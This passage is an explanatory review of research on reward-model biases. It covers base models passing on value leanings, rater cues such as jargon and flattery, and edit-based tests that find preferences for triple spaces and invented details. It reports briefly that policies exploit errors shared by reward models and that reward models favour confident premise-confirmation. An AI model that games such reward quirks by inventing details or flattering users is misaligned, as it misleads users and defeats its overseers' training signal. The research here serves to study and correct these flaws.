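Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, β is the strength of the penalty, and c(x) depends only on the prompt. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the implied reward with β = 1 is log 4, or about 1.39. But a fragment of code with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would get about 6.9, although neither model is likely to write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.35, and the fragment scores almost zero.

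To test this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The measure ranked all ten words at the top when the prompt format matched the training format. They then used it to measure the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. Among 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 Llama and Gemma pairs they examined, and the gap tended to be larger for larger models.

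In the retraining experiment, the researchers trained two reward models that differed only in their base model, Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and tested them every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

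More data narrowed the gap further. The researchers also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback, and found that closing the gap between the two models took roughly 100,000. Switching between the collections made little difference. Even 100,000 comparisons were not enough for a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the others did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest amount of data.

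Two existing reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, also showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and the researchers think this may have preserved its leanings too. A large dataset therefore does not guarantee that such a gap will close, but this result can't be used to estimate how much data ordinary training would need to close it.

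These experiments support the view that the remaining gap is a brute preference. Two models trained on identical labels still differ, so the labels cannot explain the difference. The main weakness is that the researchers fixed the random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance elements of training), so the runs do not show how much the gap would vary by chance.

### Cues learned from the comparisons

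Other preferences appear to come from the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each of these cues, they made 100 counterfactual pairs. They rewrote a response to exaggerate the cue, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. They scored the pairs with four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data.

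The researchers report that models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases. They also asked three people to judge each pair and measured how often a model disagreed with the majority, which they call the miscalibration rate. This rate averaged 39.4% for the reward models. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, so a coin toss would have matched people's choices about as well or better.

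A favoured cue is not necessarily a mistaken one. The models strongly preferred answers with lists, but so did people, and miscalibration for lists was only 12.6%. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two responses contained a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. The labels, the models and the new judges all point in the same direction, which is what we would expect of a value-relevant property. (A quick judgement in favour of a tidy list may still not survive a careful reading.)

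For jargon, when only one training response contained it, the label favoured that response only 54.4% of the time. Yet the models preferred exaggerated jargon much more often than people did. When jargon was the main difference between two answers, people liked it less than the training labels would suggest. One explanation is that technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, and the models learned to reward the terms. Across all five cues, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

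None of this proves that the imbalance in the labels caused the preference, because all four reward models learned from the same collection. A preference for jargon in the base models could produce the same scores. Training new reward models from the same base models on data without the imbalance would better separate the two explanations.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the finished models further on pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated cue. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, with large improvements for jargon and vagueness, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The improvement for jargon is little evidence of where the preference came from, since this training would probably reduce an inherited preference too.

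### Retraining with some of the data left out

If the preference came from particular training examples, a reward model trained without them should lack it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied this reasoning to individual comparisons. They trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the same data, so that each comparison was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. For each comparison, they calculated

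memorisation = average P(rater's choice) when trained on it − average P(rater's choice) when not trained on it.

If models trained on the comparison gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.9, and models trained without it gave 0.6, the memorisation score would be 0.3. A high score means that training on the other comparisons was not enough for the models to reproduce the choice.

The researchers used two collections of human preferences, PRISM and one they call COMMUNITY. In PRISM, the first responses in each conversation came from 21 chatbots, while in COMMUNITY, all the responses to a given message came from one chatbot. The researchers measured 84 properties of each response, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and looked for those that predicted when the reward models succeeded or failed.

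In PRISM, the chatbot that wrote each response was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models had no access to the chatbots' names but could recognise their styles. They strongly favoured some chatbots, usually ones that people also liked. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when a rater had rejected a favoured chatbot's answer. The models therefore used a chatbot's style as a surface cue for quality, which failed when a good chatbot gave a bad answer. Fein and colleagues describe a related effect in newer reward models, whose scores rise or fall with how closely a response resembles the writing of a particular language model.

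On COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a trace of how the dataset's creators recruited their raters. However, accuracy would also be low if this group's choices were less consistent with one another, which the experiment does not clearly rule out.

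The results for length and compliance show how a useful rule becomes a bias. Raters usually prefer longer answers and answers that do what the user asks, so the reward models learned to favour them. When a rater preferred a one-word answer or a refusal, the models had to memorise the exception, and they still favoured length and compliance on new comparisons.

Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that the associations they found between properties and performance may not be causal. They also used only five models per left-out comparison, so the estimates may be noisy. Their base model was small, with one billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

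Someone with the training data could use a similar design to investigate a single odd preference. For the invented preference for "roughly", they would train several reward models without any responses from the chatbot that used the word most. If the preference disappeared, it probably came from that chatbot's responses. They would also need control models trained with the same number of responses removed at random, because having less data can itself weaken a preference.

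### When agreement between models is evidence

Agreement between reward models is informative only if they could easily have disagreed. In an older experiment, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much a shared base model affects whether they disagree. They pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 learned from the same labels and were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For one set of dialogue preferences, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

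The reward models disagreed much more when choosing among many new answers. Given 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they scored each other's winners higher than reward models from other runs did. Agreement also fell as reinforcement learning pushed the policy away from the text it originally produced. These reward models had at most three billion parameters and are now several generations old, but the gap did not disappear in the larger ones.

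Using separate base models therefore helps, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained on the combined score of five reward models from separate pretraining runs still exploited mistakes that all five shared. Assistants overused formulaic answers, and summarisers wrote overly short summaries when the score rewarded factual accuracy. All five reward models had learned from the same data, so their agreement could not reveal flaws in that data.

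Evidence from language models suggests that models from different developers may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, independent models would match a third of the time. The paper reports that errors are substantially correlated, and that the correlation is stronger for more accurate models. If the same holds for reward models, agreement between two good ones could be less informative about their mistakes than agreement between two mediocre ones.

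*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses the same problem for panels of LLM judges. Disagreement within a panel can help find errors that only some judges make, but it cannot rank errors that every judge endorses. Adding more judges of the same sort does not help with those.

Few people would defend some of the preferences that replicate across reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, three of which shared a training procedure but had different base models. All five gave a wrong answer a lower score when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". The preference tracks something, presumably the confident tone of answers that raters liked, but a reader would be better off with the warning.

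Their results on length show that a bias must also have the same direction to count as replicated. All five models had a statistically significant length bias. The oldest favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer higher. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it. A researcher who recorded only that length affects the score would count five replications, even though some of the models have opposite preferences.

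### Varying one thing at a time

Agreement between reward models is more informative when the researcher knows what they have in common. The table lists what each kind of retraining can show about a preference that has already passed the checks for noise.

| What the researcher changes | If the preference persists | If the preference disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed of reward training | It is not an accident of one training run | It probably depended on chance in that run |
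| Only the base model | The labels support it, or both base models had it already | The first base model probably supplied it |
| Only the preference data | The base model supplied it, or both datasets contain the same cue | The first dataset probably supplied it |
| Both the base model and the data | It may track something widespread, or reflect a bias common to all of them | Either could have supplied it, or the combination |

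The most useful design is to train a reward model for every combination of base model and dataset. Suppose that adding the word "roughly" changes the score by the amounts below. The numbers are invented and are given in standard deviations of each model's scores, because raw scores have different scales.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Base model 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

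Switching from dataset A to dataset B lowers the effect by 0.6 with either base model, while switching base models lowers it by only 0.1. Most of the preference therefore comes from something in dataset A. If the 0.7 and the 0.2 changed places, most of it would come from base model 1. In practice, each cell needs several runs with different seeds, since a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

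*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* nearly fills in such a grid for agency and communion. The base model had a large effect and the choice of dataset a small one, as expected if the preference is inherited from the base model.

A preference that is strong in every cell has passed a demanding test, but the grid cannot show whether people value the property. A preference for a surface cue such as length would also be strong in every cell if the cue predicted the labels in both datasets. Outsiders often cannot run the grid because it requires the original data and training details, and Christian and colleagues complain that developers document these poorly.

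### Can an inherited preference carry information?

An inherited preference may still reflect something people value, because the base model learned from so much human writing. If a reward model favours "love" even though no rater compared it with anything, the preference might come from that writing.

The conflict between Llama and Gemma weakens this argument, because accurate readings of what the same raters value would not point in different directions. People may disagree about these values, with Llama reflecting the views of those who put freedom first and Gemma the views of those who put love first. But a developer would then be choosing between those views by choosing a base model, without consulting any raters.

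The conflict is evidence only against the part of the preference on which the models differ. Gemma-based and Llama-based models both have communion words among their ten highest-scoring answers, and this overlap could still reflect something widespread in human writing. Training on the labels also moved each model towards the other, which suggests that the raters preferred something in between and that each base model's leaning was partly an error by their standards.

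An experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt. They built reward models on five base models that had the same design and learned from samples of the same collection of text, yet the reward models often chose different answers. These differences are unlikely to reflect what people in general have written, because all five base models drew on the same writing. The researchers did not test preferences for agency or communion, so the result shows only that chance in pretraining can leave lasting preferences.

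New human judgements can settle many of these cases, and the most efficient pairs to use are those on which two reward models disagree, because every human choice then agrees with exactly one model. With 400 such pairs, each judged by a different person, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. If people sided with the Llama-based model over the Gemma-based one 60% of the time, the result would be four standard errors from an even split. A result near 50% would mean that neither model's leaning predicts people's choices on these pairs.

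## Editing responses to test a proposed explanation

Retraining can show where a preference came from, but not which property of a response the score depends on. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* that comparing the average scores of existing responses with and without a suspected attribute can mislead. For example, if the gloomy film reviews in a collection contain more typos than the cheerful ones, a reward model that penalises typos will appear to penalise gloom.

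Researchers edit responses to test whether a particular attribute affects the reward model's score. If an edit changes only that attribute, any change in the score must come from it. In practice, edits often change other things too, which limits what the results can show.

### The counterfactual test

In the counterfactual test described earlier, a language model rewrites responses with and without a proposed attribute, the reward model scores both versions, and the researcher averages the score difference over many pairs. Wang and colleagues call this average the reward model's bias strength for an attribute A:

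R(A) = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)].

They also show each pair to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge's win rate for the attribute, J(A), is the average of its verdicts, where 1 means it prefers the version with the attribute, 0 means it prefers the other, and 0.5 means a tie. They count an attribute as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favours it and the judge disfavours it.

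Suppose adding an attribute to four responses changes their scores by +2, +1, −0.5 and +1.5. The mean change, R(A), is 1.0. If the judge prefers the version without the attribute three times and declares one tie, which counts as half a win, J(A) is 0.125, and the attribute counts as a bias.

R(A) measures whether the score depends on the attribute, while J(A) estimates what people would think of it. Wang and colleagues expect that any capable judge would work, because the flaws they found are obvious to readers. That is reasonable for blatant flaws, but when nobody is sure whether an attribute is good or bad, an LLM judge's verdict is a poor substitute for asking people. Neither measure shows where a preference comes from, since a surface cue and a brute preference can produce the same R(A) and J(A).

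### A search for biases in one reward model

Wang and colleagues used these measures to search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At the time, it led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They wrote summaries of 20 topics, such as Python debugging and opinions on political figures, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts.

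To get initial proposals, the researchers gave a language model several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score. They reversed the scores, so that the answers the reward model favoured appeared worst, and asked what the low-scoring answers had in common. This encouraged the language model to propose faults.

The search then began with 64 attributes and measured R(A) and J(A) for each. It kept those that best combined a high R(A) with a low J(A), and a language model wrote four variations on each for the next round. After five rounds, the researchers checked the remaining candidates on new prompts, removed duplicates, and kept only those that seemed undesirable to people.

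This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The final test used prompts that the search had never used. Three language models rewrote the responses, and a candidate passed only if the result held for at least two of them. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge, three for only the reward model, two for only the judge, and two for neither.

The table shows five of the candidates. Each cell gives results for rewrites by GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

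| Attribute and topic | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words (political opinions) | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency (made-up events) | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing (conspiracy theories) | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |
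| Ends with "Hope this helps!" (Python debugging) | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Long bullets or paragraphs instead of short, punchy lines (TikTok ideas) | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 |

"Hope this helps!" failed the final test because the judge was evenly split, but the reward model's preference for it is as stable as any in the table. A search for undesirable preferences will discard stable preferences like this one even if they remain unexplained.

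The suggestion to see a mental health professional passed the test, although it is less clearly a flaw. In one pair, the user asks for confirmation that contrails are a cover story for chemtrails, and the edited answer adds the suggestion to a one-line refusal. Some users would find this condescending, and others might find it kind. The raters' choices would be better evidence than the judge's verdict.

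The result for TikTok ideas depends heavily on which model did the editing. GPT-5-mini's edits raised the score by more than six points, while the other two models' edits raised it by less than one. To save money, the researchers had used only GPT-5-mini for rewriting in the earlier rounds of the search. The search may therefore have favoured some attributes partly because of side effects of GPT-5-mini's edits. Consistent with this, its edits had the largest effect for all four candidates that failed the reward-model part of the final test.

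### Triple spaces between words

Wang and colleagues call the preference for triple spaces the most surprising they found. It descended from a proposal about something else:

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has small spelling mistakes or typos | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeats or doubles some words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Has wider gaps than usual between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
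| 3 | Puts three spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first proposal came from a typo in one of the sampled answers. It was wrong, since typos lowered the score, and a variation on doubled words did worse. But the search also selected for attributes that the judge disfavoured, so it kept this line of proposals long enough to produce one about triple spaces. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the search might never have tested them without the typo.

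On unseen prompts about politics, triple spaces raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1.2 means about 77 raters in 100 would choose the version with triple spaces. That version won 2% of the judge's comparisons.

The researchers then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 measurements for each. The effect on the score ranged from +2.37 for people seeking support for a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive for 11 topics, clearly negative for seven and close to zero for the other two. The simple average over the 20 topics was 0.07. A researcher who mixed the topics in equal parts would probably have concluded that spacing doesn't matter, even though it moves the score by more than two points on several topics.

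The preference held on unseen prompts, with three rewriters and across several topics, so noise cannot explain it. It also seems unlikely that people value triple spaces. Three explanations remain possible.

Triple spaces may be a surface cue. Perhaps the answers that raters or LLM judges chose on conversational topics had more irregular spacing than the ones they rejected, for example because someone had copied them from web pages. A researcher with the training comparisons could check this in minutes by counting runs of spaces in both sets.

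The preference may also be an accident of training. Extra spaces change the tokens the network receives, and if few texts in the training data had extra spaces, the labels would hardly constrain the scores of texts that do. Reward models are known to be sensitive to changes that don't affect meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that changing only the format of answers to maths problems can cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

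The remaining possibility is that the reward model penalises evasive answers and has no preference for spaces. In the published examples, many of the original answers about politics are evasive, such as a chatbot explaining that it can't take a stance. Extra spaces might make the evasion harder for the reward model to recognise, which would reduce the penalty. They would also make the qualities of a good email or a clear scientific explanation harder to recognise, which would lower its score. This would fit the pattern across topics, but it is a conjecture. It predicts that triple spaces help most when the original score is low, whatever the topic. If that is true, the underlying preference would be against evasive answers, and people may well share it.

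### Invented details

A preference from another topic is much easier to understand. For prompts about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one pair, the original answer says only that it can't provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the edited version adds a denial from the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe".

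Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a broader pattern. Before looking at the test results, they wrote a more general description that asked for specific but subtly false details about the made-up event. They told the rewriter not to change the response's length, style or tone, or whether it refused to answer. Adding the details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, about twice the effect of the quotation, but the edited responses had a win rate of 0.156 with the judge.

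The natural explanation is that the reward model treats specific detail as a surface cue. Specific details usually make an answer better, and a rater who doesn't check them can't tell true ones from false ones. A reward model trained on such raters' choices would learn to reward answers for seeming well informed. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

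Nobody has tested this explanation, or the ones for triple spaces, against the comparisons that Skywork-V2-8B learned from. This one draws on a familiar story about raters, which makes a surface cue more likely before anyone looks at the data, but the experiment shows only that the score depends on the invented details and that the judge disapproves of them. A researcher could test the story by having people rate the same pairs twice, first quickly and then after checking the facts. If the story is correct, raters should prefer the responses with invented details at first and the other responses after checking.

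The case also shows that a description can be accurate but too narrow. Training the reward model to stop rewarding uncited quotations might leave it rewarding invented dates and statistics.

### How much a search can miss

Wang and colleagues planted biases to estimate how often their search would miss a real one. They tested only the first step of the method, in which a language model proposes attributes.

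They used three attributes that a simple text-matching rule can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They made two copies of an ordinary reward model's scores. In one copy, they added a fixed amount b to the score of every answer with the attribute, to simulate the biased reward model. In the other, they subtracted b to simulate the disapproving judge. They also added random noise to both copies to imitate everything else that influences a score.

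The language model did best when some of the sampled answers had the attribute and others did not. It also proposed the right attribute when the planted bias was tiny compared with the noise, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it was not relying strictly on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It may instead name conspicuous features of the answers, and lists and headers are among the most obvious. The method would probably do worse on an unfamiliar property that only the scores could reveal.

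The test was also small, with ten trials per condition. Even a method that misses more than a quarter of such attributes could succeed in all ten by chance.

The researchers think that their search, though not exhaustive, has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive biases. To illustrate with invented numbers what a failed search implies, suppose the correct description of a preference is equally likely to be something familiar, present in about half of the samples, or something absent from all of them. If the search misses the familiar kind 10% of the time and the absent kind 95% of the time, a failure makes the absent kind 9.5 times as likely as the familiar one. The failure is therefore good evidence against familiar features, such as length and lists, but almost no evidence against a property absent from the samples.

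The search can reach some absent properties through its variations, as it did with triple spaces. Wang and colleagues compared five rounds of variation with three rounds, and with a single round that tested as many attributes. More rounds seemed to work better, but the researchers ran each version only once and say firm conclusions would need more runs.

The search discards attributes that people value and the judge approves of, because they don't count as biases under the definition. This kind of search therefore can't show whether an odd preference reflects something people value but have never named. To investigate that, a researcher would have to keep attributes with a high R(A) whatever the judge's verdict, and then ask people about them.

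### Adding an attribute and taking it away

An average over many prompts can hide a preference that changes direction, so it also helps to test explanations for particular pairs of responses. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to do this. Given a prompt and two responses, the explainer writes short descriptions of what might have earned one response the higher score. A separate language model then makes two edits for each description:

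- It adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score.
- It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, which should lower that response's score.

A description passes the two-way test only if both scores move as predicted. Before editing, a language model checks that the higher-scoring response shows the behaviour and that the lower-scoring one mostly lacks it. It also picks out the phrases to edit.

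The explainer first learned to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then proposed several descriptions for each of about 4,000 response pairs and learned to prefer those that passed the two-way test. The researchers also used its descriptions to build training data that makes reward models less biased.

The table shows results for one target, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, on 300 new response pairs with three descriptions each. "Contrastive explanations" is an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of broad attributes, such as clarity and correctness.

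| Source of the descriptions | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Best trained explainer | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Results for two other reward models followed the same pattern, with the best explainers passing the two-way test 41% and 45% of the time.

A description that has nothing to do with the preference can pass this test by luck, because the score only has to move in the right direction, by any amount. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of such descriptions would pass in both directions. Repeating the test with several rewrites, or requiring a minimum change, would make lucky passes less likely.

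A failure is hard to interpret too, because a description can fail in several ways:

- The description may be wrong. The response with the higher score had the behaviour, but the score did not depend on it.
- The description may be right, but the edit may have been clumsy, or may have introduced something else that the reward model penalises.
- The behaviour may matter only in some contexts. A list of steps could help a long answer and do nothing for a short one.
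- The higher-scoring response may have the same merit several times over, so that removing one instance costs little.

One published example suggests that the last of these is common. A user asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The better answer explains that it is a laptop and has no legs, and the worse one claims that it has four. According to one description, the better answer clarifies the context to avoid a misunderstanding. Adding such a clarification to the worse answer raised its score by 5.56, but removing it from the better answer lowered that answer's score by only 0.33. The description passed, but a slightly different edit of the better answer could easily have left its score unchanged or a little higher.

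Reber and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it need not match the effect of removing it from responses that have it, and the two can differ greatly. They note that human preferences are often asymmetric too. Researchers should therefore report the two effects separately. The effect of adding the attribute is usually more relevant to what reinforcement learning will encourage, because training pushes the policy from its present responses towards new ones.

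The test applies to individual descriptions, and a pair of responses may have one description that passes and two that fail, so the 52% failure rate does not show that 52% of the reward model's preferences are inexplicable. The 48% pass rate does not show that nearly half the preferences have an explanation either, because a correct description may account for only a small part of the difference between two scores.

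### When an edit changes more than one thing

Another example from *RewardExplainer* shows how a description can pass this kind of test for the wrong reason. A user asks why waves are always on land, and the proposed description is that the reward model favours asking which type of wave the user means. When the rewriting model added this question to the lower-scoring answer, the score rose from −4.16 to −1.69. But the new question replaced an irrelevant one about whether there are water waves on the moon. The edit therefore also removed a flaw, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from each change.

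Ratings of edit quality do not rule out such problems. Two LLM judges gave *RewardExplainer*'s edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 on a sample of 50 response pairs. Wang and colleagues had a language model compare original and edited responses and guess which attribute had been edited, and another model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right. This shows that the intended change is the most noticeable one, but a reward model's score may still depend on a less noticeable change.

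Training an explainer on test results could even make the problem worse, because the training favours descriptions whose edits move the score as predicted, even when a side effect of the edit moved it rather than the described behaviour.

Reber and colleagues developed a correction for the side effects of editing and tested it on film reviews. They chose an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that did. When they asked GPT-4o to change only how each review started, it also corrected the typos.

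One review began with a vowel, had many typos and scored −7.6. The version that GPT-4o rewrote to start with a consonant scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite gives

−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0,

which suggests that starting with a vowel costs two points. The correction is to ask GPT-4o to rewrite the rewrite, so that it starts with a vowel again. This second rewrite scored −5.6, and comparing the two rewrites gives

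−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

The typos are missing from both rewrites, so they no longer affect the comparison. In symbols, if Re(y, 1) means "rewrite y to have the attribute" and Re(y, 0) means "rewrite y to lack it", the estimate for a response that starts with the attribute is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

For a response y that starts without the attribute, the researcher rewrites y to add the attribute, giving Re(y, 1), then rewrites that version to remove it, giving Re(Re(y, 1), 0). The researcher compares these two rewrites and leaves the original response out of the formula.

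As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the estimates from a single rewrite and from simply sorting the reviews moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The previous section's experiment on how four reward models respond to jargon, lists and other cues also compared rewrites with other rewrites.

The correction is exact on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it changes a vowel to a consonant as when it does the reverse. The side effects must also change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present.

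The assumption about direction fails for many attributes. Adding detail tends to lengthen an answer, and removing it tends to shorten it. When this happens, the more detailed version is longer in both rewrites, and the effect of length does not cancel. The researcher can tell the rewriter to keep the length constant, as Wang and colleagues did for invented details, but the rewriter may then cut something else to make room.

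On several leading reward models of the time, sorting responses by length gave much larger estimates of length's effect than the double-rewrite method. Reber and colleagues suggest that reports of length bias may mainly reflect how people measured it. Their findings apply to the models and datasets they tested, and Fein and colleagues have since found problems with length in newer reward models.

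The results for Skywork-V2-8B lack the double-rewrite correction. Most sampled answers already lacked the attributes, so Wang and colleagues skipped the second rewrite and compared each original with a single edited version. As a safeguard, they used three rewriters from different companies. This protects against one rewriter's quirks, but all three might correct the same mistakes. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models, so an edit could change a score simply by making an answer sound more like the model that edited it.

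This worry is small for triple spaces. The three rewriters produced almost identical distributions of score changes, and tidier text would not explain why the effect reverses between topics. A researcher could remove the remaining doubt by inserting the spaces with a short program, which would leave every word unchanged. Such a program can't add a plausible false detail to an answer, so evidence about invented details has to come from imperfect rewrites. That evidence is stronger if the effect still appears after a double rewrite and in edits made by people.

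## How much of a reward model can be put into words

A counterfactual test examines one proposed description at a time, but researchers can also measure how much of a reward model's behaviour a list of descriptions explains. They list what the model seems to reward, have an LLM judge use the list to choose between responses, and count how often the judge and the reward model pick the same one. The residual is the share of choices on which they differ.

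If the two agree on 760 of 1,000 new pairs, the residual is 24%. Much of that 24% may have causes other than parts of the reward model that nobody can explain.

### What adds to the residual

One cause is that the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a description, applied perfectly, would match the reward model's choice on a share a of pairs, and the judge applies it correctly on a share q. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the description's, then

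agreement = a·q + (1 − a)·(1 − q).

The last term covers pairs where the description is wrong but the judge misapplies it and so makes the right choice. With a = 0.9 and q = 0.82, agreement is 0.738 + 0.018, or about 76%. A judge who never errs would reach the same agreement using a description that is right on only 76% of pairs. To estimate q, researchers could write a program that scores responses by a known rule, give the judge that rule, and measure how often the judge's choices match the program's.

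Noise in human choices limits how well a description can predict them. If an average of 75 raters in 100 would choose the more popular response in a pair, even a perfect description predicts only 75% of individual votes, and the 25% it misses doesn't reflect any preference it left out. A reward model has no such noise, but some of its choices are very close. A wrong prediction on a pair where the model gives one response a 51% chance of winning adds as much to the residual as a wrong prediction on a pair where it gives 95%.

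The length and scope of the description also matter. A single page of criteria for every kind of prompt will miss a preference that holds only for recipes. A longer description can include it, but the judge may then lose track of the other criteria. At the extreme, a list of all the responses the researchers have seen, with their scores, would reproduce every old choice without predicting any new ones. Researchers therefore measure the residual on pairs they did not use to write the description.

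The residual can also be misleadingly small. An LLM judge already shares many of the reward model's preferences, so the two would agree fairly often even if the judge were given no description. Only the increase in agreement over that baseline can be attributed to the description.

### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

OpenAI's method for writing such descriptions automatically is called ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. Sodhi and colleagues use it to search for a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, that makes an LLM judge imitate a given reward model. They look for the rubric that minimises

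average of KL( P_RM(y₁ over y₂), P_judge(y₁ over y₂, given the rubric) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives y₁ a 90% chance and the judge gives it 60%, the penalty is 0.23. If the judge gives it 40%, the penalty is 0.55. If the reward model gives y₁ only 52% and the judge gives it 40%, the penalty is 0.03. The search therefore puts little weight on close comparisons, although each one counts as much as any other in the percentage of matching choices that the researchers later report.

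A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a judge applies each one to a set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like those that matched the reward model best. The researchers also rewrite the language model's instructions based on the results of earlier attempts, and the cycle repeats.

ARGO was applied to two chat reward models, one that had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. In the general population's rubric, relevance and concrete results such as code or lists ranked above accuracy, and the judge was told to value them highly "even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise and confirming it in a confident tone. The experts' rubric favoured exact answers without extra options,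 and refusals under 60 words. It penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

These differences do not show that the two groups would disagree about the same answers. The groups saw different prompts and responses, as Sodhi and colleagues point out, so the rubrics reflect both what people were shown and what they liked.

Early rubrics for the experts' reward model contained complicated rules, such as a cap on the overall score if a response invented a citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better. Sodhi and colleagues note that the early rules were easy to misapply, which suggests that some of the early residual came from the judge misapplying them.

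ARGO also produced a rubric for the webpage reward model that preferred a page with broken buttons. The rubric gave more weight to content, layout and typography than to usability and reliability. The training comparisons were about appearance, so the preference has an ordinary explanation, which the rubric makes easy to see. The researchers suggest adding a separate measure of whether pages work.

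### What the figures of 76% and 64% mean

For the general population, rubrics reached about 76% accuracy when ARGO learned from the reward model's scores, and about 64% when it learned directly from users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the scores did better because the reward model smooths over noise in the users' choices.

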